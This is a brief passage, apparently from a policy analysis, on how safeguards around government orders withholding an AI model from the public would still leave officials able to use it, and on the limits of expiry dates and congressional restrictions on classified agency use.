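The safeguards also would not stop officials from using a model while denying it to the public. An expiry date would restore the public's access but would not end the government's. Congress could limit agencies to testing and defensive use while an order is in force, but if that use is classified, mostly other officials would check compliance.
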